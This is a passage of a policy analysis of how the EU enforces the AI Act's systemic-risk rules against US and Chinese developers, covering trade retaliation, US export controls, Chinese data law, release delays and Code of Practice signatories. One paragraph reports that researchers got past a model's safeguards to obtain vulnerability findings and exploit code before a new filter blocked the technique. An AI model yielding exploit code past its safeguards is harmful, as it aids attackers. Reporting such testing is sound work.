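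Article 93 applies only to providers. A European firm that runs downloaded weights on its own machines is usually not the model's provider, so the Commission cannot use that article to make it stop. The same goes for a repository that hosts copies uploaded by others. National authorities can act against some AI systems built on the model, but they would have to find and deal with each one separately.

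An order could still reduce use of the model. Models as large as V4-Pro need expensive servers, so most people use them through hosting companies. Large hosts might drop a model that the Commission had declared unsafe, even without an order addressed to them, and European product makers would probably look for a replacement. This would mainly affect businesses that want to obey the law. Someone who wanted the model for a cyberattack could keep using a private copy or rent servers outside Europe.

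The Commission therefore has to act before a developer uploads open weights. The developer's notification may give it some warning. But an interim ban requires evidence of an infringement, and a developer might not legally count as a provider until it has placed the model on the market. The Commission would have to show that the developer had already breached a duty that applies during development, such as assessing the model's risks. It would also need the developer's cooperation, since a laboratory with no assets in Europe could upload the weights despite a ban.

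## How the US and Chinese governments limit the EU's reach

A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou answers to its own government as well as to the European Commission. That government can interfere with the AI Act by punishing the EU for enforcing it (for example, with tariffs), forbidding the developer to comply, or controlling whether foreigners may use the developer's model. This last power affects which models are available in Europe for the EU to regulate.

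The United States has mostly threatened punishment, though for 18 days in June 2026 it also controlled access to two leading models. China has stronger laws against compliance but does not appear to have used them against the AI Act.

### Tariff threats and visa bans

Most American pressure concerns other EU laws, especially the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets competition rules for the largest online platforms. This pressure matters for AI because the Commission enforces both those laws and the AI rules, often against the same companies.

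The main US tool for trade retaliation is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the government's chief trade negotiator, investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. The practices do not have to breach a trade agreement.

In December 2025, less than two weeks after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, USTR warned that it could impose "fees or restrictions on foreign services". It named companies including SAP, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*. A Commission spokesperson replied that EU tech rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies".

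The State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans the same month. The US government accused all five of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The Commission condemned the bans and asked for an explanation.

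The threats grew in the summer of 2026. In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, 25 members of Congress asked him to open trade investigations into EU tech rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). On 24 July, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). An €890 million fine on Google under the DMA prompted the investigation, and Trump was also considering a tariff (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*).

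No tariff appears to have followed from that announcement by early December. The United States did propose new tariffs on the EU and 13 other trading partners in November, but it based them on excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

None of these measures appears to be based on the systemic-risk rules. The administration has rejected global governance of AI and has opposed those rules mainly through diplomacy. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU reportedly wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code, including its safety chapter, three months later.

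### What the Commission has conceded

The Commission has agreed to talk about its digital laws but has changed little in them under American pressure. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not make online services pay fees for using telecoms networks. The Commission insisted that its existing digital laws were not part of the deal. The Washington think tank ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying in April 2026 that the two sides were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever". The Commission still fined Google under that law three months later.

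American pressure may have more effect on timing. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly delayed another fine against Google for a few days because its trade commissioner was worried about American retaliation. It then fined the company €2.95 billion. The 2026 postponement of duties for high-risk AI systems also suited American companies, but many European businesses had asked for it too, and it did not affect the systemic-risk rules. Outsiders cannot tell whether the threats have discouraged the Commission from opening cases.

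### Do the rules discriminate against American companies?

Trump has said that digital taxes and market regulations discriminate against American technology and "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies". ITIF (2026) cites this statement with approval. Its argument is about the DMA, but much of it could apply to AI. The think tank argues that European technology firms have long operated freely in the United States while American firms face special rules in Europe, and that other countries copy EU laws, which multiplies the cost. It recommends using Section 301 as a bargaining tool and warns against a wider trade war.

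An American critic could add that Europe is regulating an industry in which it has few leading companies. European lawmakers therefore face few of the consequences if the rules slow AI development, while American developers must answer to officials Americans did not elect for their training and security practices in the United States. Fines based on worldwide turnover also take a share of what the companies earned outside Europe.

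The European reply is that the AI Act classifies models by capability and reach, regardless of nationality, so it applies to Mistral and to Chinese developers on the same terms. A foreign company that chooses to sell in Europe must meet European safety rules, just as a German carmaker must meet American ones to sell in the United States. If American companies make most of the riskiest models, a neutral rule about risk will mostly affect them. Basing fines on worldwide turnover keeps them from being trivial for very large companies, and EU competition law uses the same basis for European companies.

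The European side has the better argument about the text of the AI Act, but the American complaint is stronger on enforcement. The Commission has publicly questioned only two developers about safety incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese laboratory with no European assets. But both American companies had disclosed serious incidents, so the Commission had an obvious reason to start with them.

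### Could Washington forbid compliance?

The United States appears to have no law that forbids companies from complying with the AI Act. It has come closer with other EU rules. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, warned large technology companies that they might break that law if they censored Americans or weakened Americans' privacy to satisfy foreign governments. He named the Digital Services Act in the warning.

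A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would have barred many American companies from complying with an EU law on environmental and human rights checks in supply chains. Congress does not appear to have passed it. A similar full prohibition on complying with EU AI rules would create a direct conflict between US and EU law. There was no such conflict in *Gencor*, because the companies could obey both authorities.

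### The export controls of June 2026

Some developers choose to withhold models from Europe, but in June 2026 the US government made that decision for Anthropic. The company had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme that uses Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

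On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

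The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, attackers could have used other models to get most of what the order kept from them. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, and the government may have worried about what else the technique could get Fable to do.

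Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | Vetted Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Some US organisations |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | Some US organisations |
| By 10 September | Users worldwide | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also has access |

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to report serious misuse quickly to the US government and to give officials earlier access to future models, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before release. Ten days before the order, Trump had set up a system for vetting new models that was voluntary for developers (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*,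 2026). The episode showed developers that refusing to cooperate could hurt them.

American allies got no exemption. The British government asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commission's spokesperson acknowledged the cybersecurity concerns but said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Several European politicians called for less dependence on American AI.

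Some of them called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Christakis rejects that description in *The Anthropic episode*, and the evidence supports him, because the order covered every foreign country and in practice cut off Americans too. Whatever its motive, Washington showed that it could remove a leading model from Europe within hours.

### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations let it require a licence when a controlled item might reach military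 intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The department had never treated a model as a controlled technology, or access to one as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought the department lacked this power. The rule on military intelligence is also tied to particular countries, so it is an odd basis for a ban that covered Germans and Canadians.

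Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that it is hard to say a developer has released its technology when users see only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. The government could respond that a rival can train a copy on a large number of those answers. The essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not count giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

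A Lawfare article published before the letter was public was more sympathetic, finding "at least a facially plausible legal framework" in the export rules. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, and no court appears to have decided whether they were lawful.

### ENISA's wait for Mythos

The order came while ENISA was negotiating for access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic would let the agency join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. ENISA probably could not yet use the model on 12 June, though reports differ.

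DigitalToday reports that Anthropic told the EU it needed government approval to provide Mythos, and the Commission held talks with the US administration about it.

On 10 September, three months after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its first partners, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to the model. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. It received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much sooner, within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

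The export order explains only part of the delay, because the Commission's announcement came more than ten weeks after the order was withdrawn. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes much of the wait to negotiations over the nature and scope of ENISA's access. The US government may also have had informal influence after the licence requirement ended, because Anthropic was still coordinating with it on which foreign partners could use Mythos.

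From 2 August, when its enforcement powers began, the Commission could also formally demand access to Mythos. Its spokesperson had said earlier that it would then make sure it received access if needed, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports. There is no public sign that it used those powers, so nobody yet knows whether a formal demand would have worked faster.

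### An EU evaluation under American export controls

A future US order could put a developer in a more difficult position by conflicting with an EU request for access. Suppose the AI Office asks to evaluate an American model under Article 92 while a similar licence requirement is in force. The office's testers in Brussels are foreign nationals, so the developer would need a licence to give them even an API account. The developer would risk criminal penalties in the United States if it gave them access without a licence, and the Commission could fine it if it refused.

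The Commission would probably not heavily fine, if it fined at all, a developer that had been refused a licence. It could restrict the model in Europe instead, but an American order might already have done that. The EU and the US would have to settle the matter between themselves.

The developer would face the most difficulty if the Commission asked for the model's weights, as its July 2026 regulation allows. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology, unlike ordinary use of a model. A US order would therefore have its firmest legal basis when the EU asks for weights, the deepest access it can request.

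None of this happened in June, when the Commission did not yet have enforcement powers.

### China's blocking rules and data law

China's best-known defence against foreign law is a set of rules that its Ministry of Commerce issued in January 2021 on the "unjustified extra-territorial application" of foreign legislation. A Chinese company must report to the ministry within 30 days if a foreign law stops it from doing normal business with a third country. The ministry and other agencies then consider whether the law breaches international law and how it affects China's interests, and they can issue an order forbidding compliance. A Chinese company that loses money because someone complied anyway can sue for compensation, and a company that needs to comply can ask for an exemption.

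Because these rules refer to a third country, they fit an American law that stops a Chinese company from trading with Iran better than they fit the AI Act, which mostly regulates what a Chinese company supplies to Europe itself. Beijing could try to invoke them if, for example, an EU restriction disrupted a Shenzhen laboratory's sales to a Korean app maker with customers in France, but it would have difficulty applying them to an ordinary request for documents.

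China's Data Security Law of 2021 is a more serious obstacle. Under Article 36, organisations and individuals in China may not give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the relevant Chinese authorities. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, which includes compute records, test results and incident logs. A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (roughly €600,000), and the authorities can suspend the company's business or revoke its licences. They can also fine the people responsible.

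China can punish foreign officials as well. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, allows entry bans and asset freezes against people behind measures that Beijing considers discriminatory.

### A request to a developer in Hangzhou

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou runs its API from China and has an authorised representative in Dublin. The AI Office gives the developer four weeks to supply its training compute records, safety test results and a description of how it protects its model weights.

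It must first work out where the information is, because Article 36 covers only data stored in China. The representative should already hold a copy of the technical documentation in Ireland and can probably hand it over without new approval, although the developer may have needed permission under other Chinese rules to send it abroad. The raw test results and security records are likely to be in Hangzhou.

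The developer's lawyers must then decide whether the AI Office is a "law enforcement body". The law does not define the term, but in Chinese usage it commonly includes administrative regulators. A formal request backed by fines looks like law enforcement, but it is less clear whether an informal talk with the AI Office does. Publishing a training summary differs from both because it is addressed to the public, which may help explain why several Chinese developers have published one.

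If approval is necessary, the developer has to find out who can give it, because Article 36 doesn't name a ministry. The article also sets no deadline for a decision. The developer could ask the AI Office for more time and send the information it already holds in Ireland. The Chinese government might then approve the request, allow only part of the answer, refuse or not reply.

If Beijing refuses, the developer must break either EU or Chinese law. The EU's fine could be far larger than China's, but the EU may not be able to collect it. Chinese authorities can close the business and fine its managers personally. A developer with most of its staff and customers in China would almost certainly obey Beijing.

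The Commission would not have to accept Chinese law as an excuse. It could consider a developer's genuine attempt to get approval when setting a fine, or it could restrict the model because it could not check the model's safety. If the weights are public, the AI Office could download and test the model without asking anyone, though it would still lack the records.

### What Beijing has done so far

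There is no public case of Beijing blocking an answer to the AI Office, and no Chinese developer has publicly cited the Data Security Law as a reason for not answering. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The dispute was about the EU's jurisdiction, and there was no sign of an order from Beijing.

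A closer precedent is a 2024 EU subsidies case. The Commission demanded that the Dutch and Polish subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, hand over emails held on servers in China. Nuctech argued that this could breach Chinese law. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand that August. The ruling was provisional, but it suggests that companies cannot avoid EU investigations simply by keeping their records in China.

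The Chinese government has also made concessions when its companies had enough to lose. For years it kept US regulators from fully inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Those companies faced removal from the exchanges under a 2020 US law, and in 2022 the Chinese government agreed to inspections in Hong Kong. The EU has less leverage over AI developers, because a Chinese laboratory that releases its model weights for free may earn very little in Europe.

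## Why developers comply, delay or withhold models

A Chinese laboratory that gives its weights away may have little to lose in Europe, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell subscriptions and API access there. A foreign developer that takes the systemic-risk rules seriously has five main options:

- comply worldwide, with one model and one set of safety practices for every market;
- offer a separate EU version, for instance with an extra filter or without a particular feature;
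- delay the European launch until its lawyers are comfortable with it;
- publish the weights under a licence that excludes the EU;
- withdraw from the EU market altogether.

A developer could also sell in Europe and ignore the rules, at the risk of a fine. Large companies mix these responses. Meta has launched some models in Europe promptly, held back others and refused to license several more to European companies.

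### The Brussels Effect

If developers comply worldwide, EU rules also shape the models that Americans and Asians use. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels Effect in 2012: EU rules spread abroad because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than in Europe alone. Microsoft, for instance, extended the main rights in the EU's privacy law to its customers worldwide in 2018. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect:

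- the EU market is large enough that companies want to stay in it;
- the EU has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules;
- it chooses stricter rules than other countries;
- companies cannot escape the rules by moving, because the rules follow consumers, who stay where they are;
- companies cannot easily, or cheaply, follow one standard in Europe and another elsewhere.

The AI Act meets some of these conditions better than others. The EU has about 450 million mostly wealthy residents, which matters a great deal to a company that sells chatbots but much less to one that releases model weights for free. Chapter V is stricter than American federal law, though California's rules on frontier models narrow the gap. A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Singapore would not escape the Act if it still sold in Germany. Enforcement capacity is a weaker point because the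 AI Office's evaluation unit is small.

Regional blocking most clearly undermines the last condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can check where a customer is and refuse the request, or answer it with a feature switched off, whereas a carmaker needs a different production line to sell a different car in Europe.

In a 2022 report, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft AI Act. They thought the effect was especially likely for large American technology companies with products in the Act's high-risk category. They wrote before lawmakers added the systemic-risk rules, but their analysis of how early in production a company has to split its product into two versions also applies well to those rules. An early split is expensive because the company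 repeats most of the work, while a late one may cost very little.

By that test, the duties of a systemic-risk provider differ considerably:

| Measure | Can a developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Leaving certain copyrighted works out of the training data | Rarely, because a second version needs its own training run |
| Assessing risks during training | No, if all markets get the same model |
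| Protecting the weights from theft | Rarely, because a thief needs only one copy |
| Filtering dangerous answers | Yes, by the customer's location |
| Switching off a feature, such as voice or image analysis | Yes |
| Reporting incidents to the AI Office | Yes, though the investigation behind the report helps everyone |

Suppose leaving some works out of the training data would make a model slightly worse and cost its developer €50 million a year in sales outside Europe. Training a second model for Europe would cost €200 million. The developer would then train one model under the European data rules and offer it everywhere, at least if it expected to replace the model within a few years. Now suppose a filter the AI Office wants would annoy customers and cost €20 million in sales elsewhere, but limiting it to European accounts would cost €1 million. The developer would filter only requests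 from European accounts.

The Brussels Effect is most plausible for training, testing and security, which are done before a customer sends a request. It is weak for safeguards that the developer adds afterwards. It also depends on the developer staying in Europe. A company cannot use regional blocking to apply EU rules to only part of a training run, but it can use it to leave the European market, or enter late, while selling the same model elsewhere.

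### When leaving Europe would pay

A simple calculation shows how much European business a company needs before staying is worthwhile. Start with the worst case, in which a developer is certain to receive the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover for each year it stays. Let T be its annual worldwide turnover, s the share of T that comes from the EU, and m its profit margin on European sales. A year in Europe earns m × s × T and costs 0.03 × T. T cancels out, so staying pays if

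m × s > 0.03.

At a profit margin of 30%, the fine would equal a company's European profit if Europe provided 10% of its turnover. For example, a company with a turnover of €10 billion, including €1 billion from Europe, would earn €300 million there and lose all of it to the fine.

These numbers are illustrative, because developers rarely publish their European revenue or margins. The relevant margin subtracts only the costs that would disappear if the developer left Europe, such as servers and sales staff for European customers. It doesn't subtract the cost of training the model, which would remain. A developer that loses money overall may therefore still have good reason to keep its European customers.

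The worst case is also unrealistic, because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. A better version of the sum includes the yearly chance of a maximum fine, p, and the yearly cost of compliance, c, as a share of worldwide turnover. Staying then pays if

m × s > c + 0.03 × p.

| Margin in Europe (m) | Compliance cost (c) | Chance of a maximum fine (p) | Break-even EU share (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
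| 30% | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 15% | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 100% | 11.7% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 0 | 1.7% |

For the company with €10 billion in turnover, a compliance cost of 0.5% is €50 million a year, enough for a large team of lawyers and safety testers. Even with that expense, a small European business would justify staying once a maximum fine became unlikely. The fine matters more to the choice between complying and ignoring the rules. At these figures, compliance saves money only if it lowers the yearly chance of a maximum fine by more than about 17 percentage points. A company that expects little enforcement might take the risk, although the Commission can also restrict its model and bad publicity could drive customers away.

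The calculation is different for a small developer because the maximum fine is never below €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, that is 15% of turnover. If the company had a 30% profit margin and was certain to be fined the maximum, its European profits would cover the fine only if Europe made up at least half of its sales.

Leaving does not cancel liability for past sales, so the Commission could still fine a developer that broke the rules in 2026 and left in 2027. The developer would owe the fine either way, so it should not affect the choice to stay or leave, except that collecting it would be harder if the company had no remaining European assets. Withdrawal may not end every duty either. If Andrš is right about in-house models, a company that stopped selling in Europe but kept engineers in Dublin working with the model could remain in dispute with the AI Office.

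Delay costs much less than withdrawal because customers can usually keep using the previous model. Suppose a company earns 20% of its worldwide turnover in Europe, and a new model would raise that European revenue by a quarter. At a 30% margin, launching there three months late would cost the company less than 0.4% of its annual worldwide turnover. A company might well accept that to avoid a legal mistake or to put pressure on a regulator.

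The formula omits some factors. A multinational bank may want one AI supplier for Madrid and New York, so a developer that left Europe could lose American sales too. A rival that stayed would gain customers and experience. But a developer might worry more about showing the AI Office its weights than about the cost of compliance.

### How often companies delayed releases before enforcement

The best evidence of what companies have done comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which also published Siegmann and Anderljung's report. The paper covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI's researchers compared release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

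The researchers found that 11% of the releases (about 41) came late to the EU or never arrived, compared with 7% (about 26) for the UK. They sorted 68 cases by cause, apparently counting a model twice if it was late in both places. They tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that was not ready, leaving three without a clear main cause.

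Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, particularly the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video ran into more trouble than text-only models. The UK kept a version of the EU's privacy law after Brexit, so the text of the law cannot explain much of the gap between 11% and 7%. GovAI's researchers attribute the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

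Researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. This counters companies and politicians who blame the Act for every missing product, but we can learn little from it about the systemic-risk rules as they now operate. The duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten of the months in the data, and the Commission could not fine anyone until more than two months after the data end. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could create barriers later.

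The study has other limits. It relies on public sources, which are often the company's own explanation, and companies have an interest in blaming regulation for products that were late for other reasons. It counts each release once, whether it is a flagship model or a minor variant. It also covers only four companies, all American, and leaves out Chinese developers and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

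Europeans seldom had to wait for the best model. The study ranked models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and found only one case in which the top-ranked model reached the EU late. In 2024, Anthropic opened the web version of Claude 3 Opus to Europeans 71 days after Americans. European businesses could use the same model through the API from the first day, so whatever delayed the web version, Anthropic evidently did not think it had to keep the model itself out of Europe.

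Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model, although they limited some specialised models to selected organisations. GovAI's researchers suggest this is because the companies had built up their legal departments and privacy regulators had clarified the rules. They add that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier, and the export controls of June 2026 support this view. That same month, OpenAI restricted a limited release to the United States (Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026).

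In Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, says lawmakers should treat delayed access as one of the drawbacks of regulation when they design and apply the rules. That seems right, though the harm from a delay depends on the product. Most people lose little by waiting ten weeks for a chatbot, but a delay in getting a model that finds security holes could leave European companies exposed.

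### Meta's licences

Meta had the highest rate of delays and non-releases in GovAI's data, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. It is also the best-known American developer to exclude Europe from a licence. The restriction covers the multimodal models, those that handle images as well as text, in its open-weight Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 families. Under the policy for Llama 4, Meta grants no rights in these models to anyone domiciled in the EU or to any company with its principal place of business there.

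The restriction still allows a company based outside the EU to build a product on these models and sell it to Europeans, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. For example, a company in Boston could use Llama 4 in an app that reads medical images, have engineers in its Berlin office write the code, and sell the app to a hospital in Lyon. A start-up based in Lyon could not build the same app, and the Berlin engineers could not use the model for a private project, although they could use someone else's app that contains it.

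Text-only models are outside the restriction. When Hugging Face user ptrdvn asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether it applied to Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's team began its reply by noting that the model handles only text. Meta also used a technical block for the Llama 3.2 multimodal models. Durner noted at the time, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, that visitors to the models' Hugging Face pages saw a message that Meta had disallowed access in the EU.

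Meta's EU exclusion for Llama was poorly suited to avoiding the AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, an exclusion has to cover products that other companies build with the model and sell in the EU, and Meta expressly allows those. The timing also does not fit an attempt to avoid the Act, because Meta published Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, before the duties for general-purpose models began.

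Data protection is a more likely reason. In June 2024, the Irish privacy regulator got Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta then announced that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in Europe because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It resumed training in May 2025, after the regulator reviewed a revised plan.

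Meta's more recent open models appear to be available to Europeans. According to its *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026), Meta released that 30-billion-parameter model in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no regional exclusions. In October it released a model with 816 billion parameters. The announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), mentions "limited commercial terms" but no exclusion for Europe. Meta became more open towards Europe while the AI Act became stricter for it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Act caused the earlier restriction.

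Chinese developers have used exclusions too. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator from December 2024, does not apply in the EU or the UK. This exclusion is much broader than Meta's clause and closer to what the Commission's guidelines require. It also confuses ordinary users. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for image and video software, Arunderan asked whether someone in the EU could use the model, publish the videos on YouTube or sell them, since the software offered the model by default. Such an exclusion costs the developer almost nothing if the developer earns no money from the weights, and European users have to work out the risk themselves.

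### Releases since August 2026

In the roughly four months since enforcement began, no developer appears to have withheld a systemic-risk model from Europe and publicly blamed Chapter V. OpenAI has published a European training summary for GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of the period. But companies do not always announce decisions not to launch a model, and four months is too short to show whether enforcement will change their plans.

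The clearest delay since August involves Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which can book appointments, send emails and buy things for its user. Meta announced Muse on 8 September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). It launched first in the United States, then in Canada, and reached the UK in November (iTouch.hu, *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban*, 2026). Meta released it in the EU on 7 December, 90 days after the American launch (*Meet Muse*, 2026).

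Meta does not seem to have given a reason for the wait, but the systemic-risk rules are an unlikely one. Muse runs on Muse Spark, a model Meta announced in April 2026. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model dates its placement on the EU market to the same month. Any Chapter V duties for Muse Spark therefore already applied while Meta was holding back the agent. An updated version from the same pre-training run would not change this.

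The British launch suggests that laws other than the AI Act also matter. The UK has no equivalent of the Act, but Meta revised Muse's terms of use in talks with the UK's competition regulator before launching there, and made a voluntary monitoring commitment to the data protection regulator, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). An agent that reads people's email and shops for them raises privacy and consumer protection questions in any country. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) describes separate settings in the EU version for which accounts the agent can use and whether conversations can help train Meta's models. The training setting is on by default.

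Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, in October. The AI Act's open-source exemptions do not cover systemic-risk models, and Muse Wonder is probably one, since Meta says it matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. The Act therefore gives Meta little reason to publish the weights, although Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, argued that Meta's duties in Europe would depend on whether it published them.

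### Who signed the Code of Practice

A company's decision to sign or refuse to sign the Code of Practice also shows how it intends to respond to the EU rules. Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories when the Commission published the first list in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories and one company that had signed only one chapter.

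| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and 12 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and all other large Chinese developers |

The full signatories include the American companies with the most to gain from good relations with the AI Office. They also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. Several had already published safety frameworks, so the safety chapter required less change from them than it would have from a company without one. The US administration, however, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

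Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, as Euronews (2025) reported. Meta says it tested Muse Spark Open against its own framework for severe risks before release, so it does not object to safety testing as such. But it declined to commit to the Commission's version of how to do this, and it kept the right to argue about what the Act requires.

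A developer can dislike the Code and still decide that the European market is worth the trouble. Meta refused the Code but remains in Europe and subject to Chapter V. Its training summary for Muse Spark names an Irish subsidiary as the provider, and it filed another summary for its image generator, Muse Image, with a European market date of 7 July 2026.

xAI split the Code. It accepted the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", according to TechInformed. It must therefore show the AI Office in some other way that it meets its copyright and transparency duties. This choice is interesting because the safety chapter contains the heaviest demands on paper. For some developers the harder part may be telling outsiders what they trained on, especially while copyright owners are suing AI companies.

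None of the large Chinese developers signed the EU's code of practice, and they have said little in public about why. Their European revenue may be too small to justify the work. Signing would also commit them to giving the AI Office information that Chinese law might stop them from sending.

Some Chinese developers have nevertheless started to file documents. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found a training summary from only one, MiniMax, in the first week of August. The group later counted several more, including DeepSeek. The AI Office had sent out its copyright questions in the meantime, which may well have contributed to the increase. But AIAL complained that the documents were very hard to find, so part of the increase could be summaries it had missed earlier.

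A developer can file a summary without complying in full. AIAL gave most of the summaries it assessed in August a C for transparency and a C- or D for usefulness. None of the companies had listed the websites they had copied, although the Commission asks for them in its template. Many developers seem to have chosen to put less effort into compliance, producing the required document and waiting to see whether the AI Office objects.

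### Are the delays political pressure?

Many European policymakers suspect that American companies hold back products to turn voters and businesses against EU rules. The suspicion dates mainly from 2024, when Apple, Meta and OpenAI launched AI products elsewhere first. In Davies's *Why OpenAI’s Voice Mode, Meta’s Llama and Apple’s AI won’t be coming*, Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations called holding back products "a great tactic" for companies that wanted lighter rules. Bill Echikson of the think tank CEPA attributed the delays mainly to legal uncertainty in the same article, but thought the companies might also be applying pressure.

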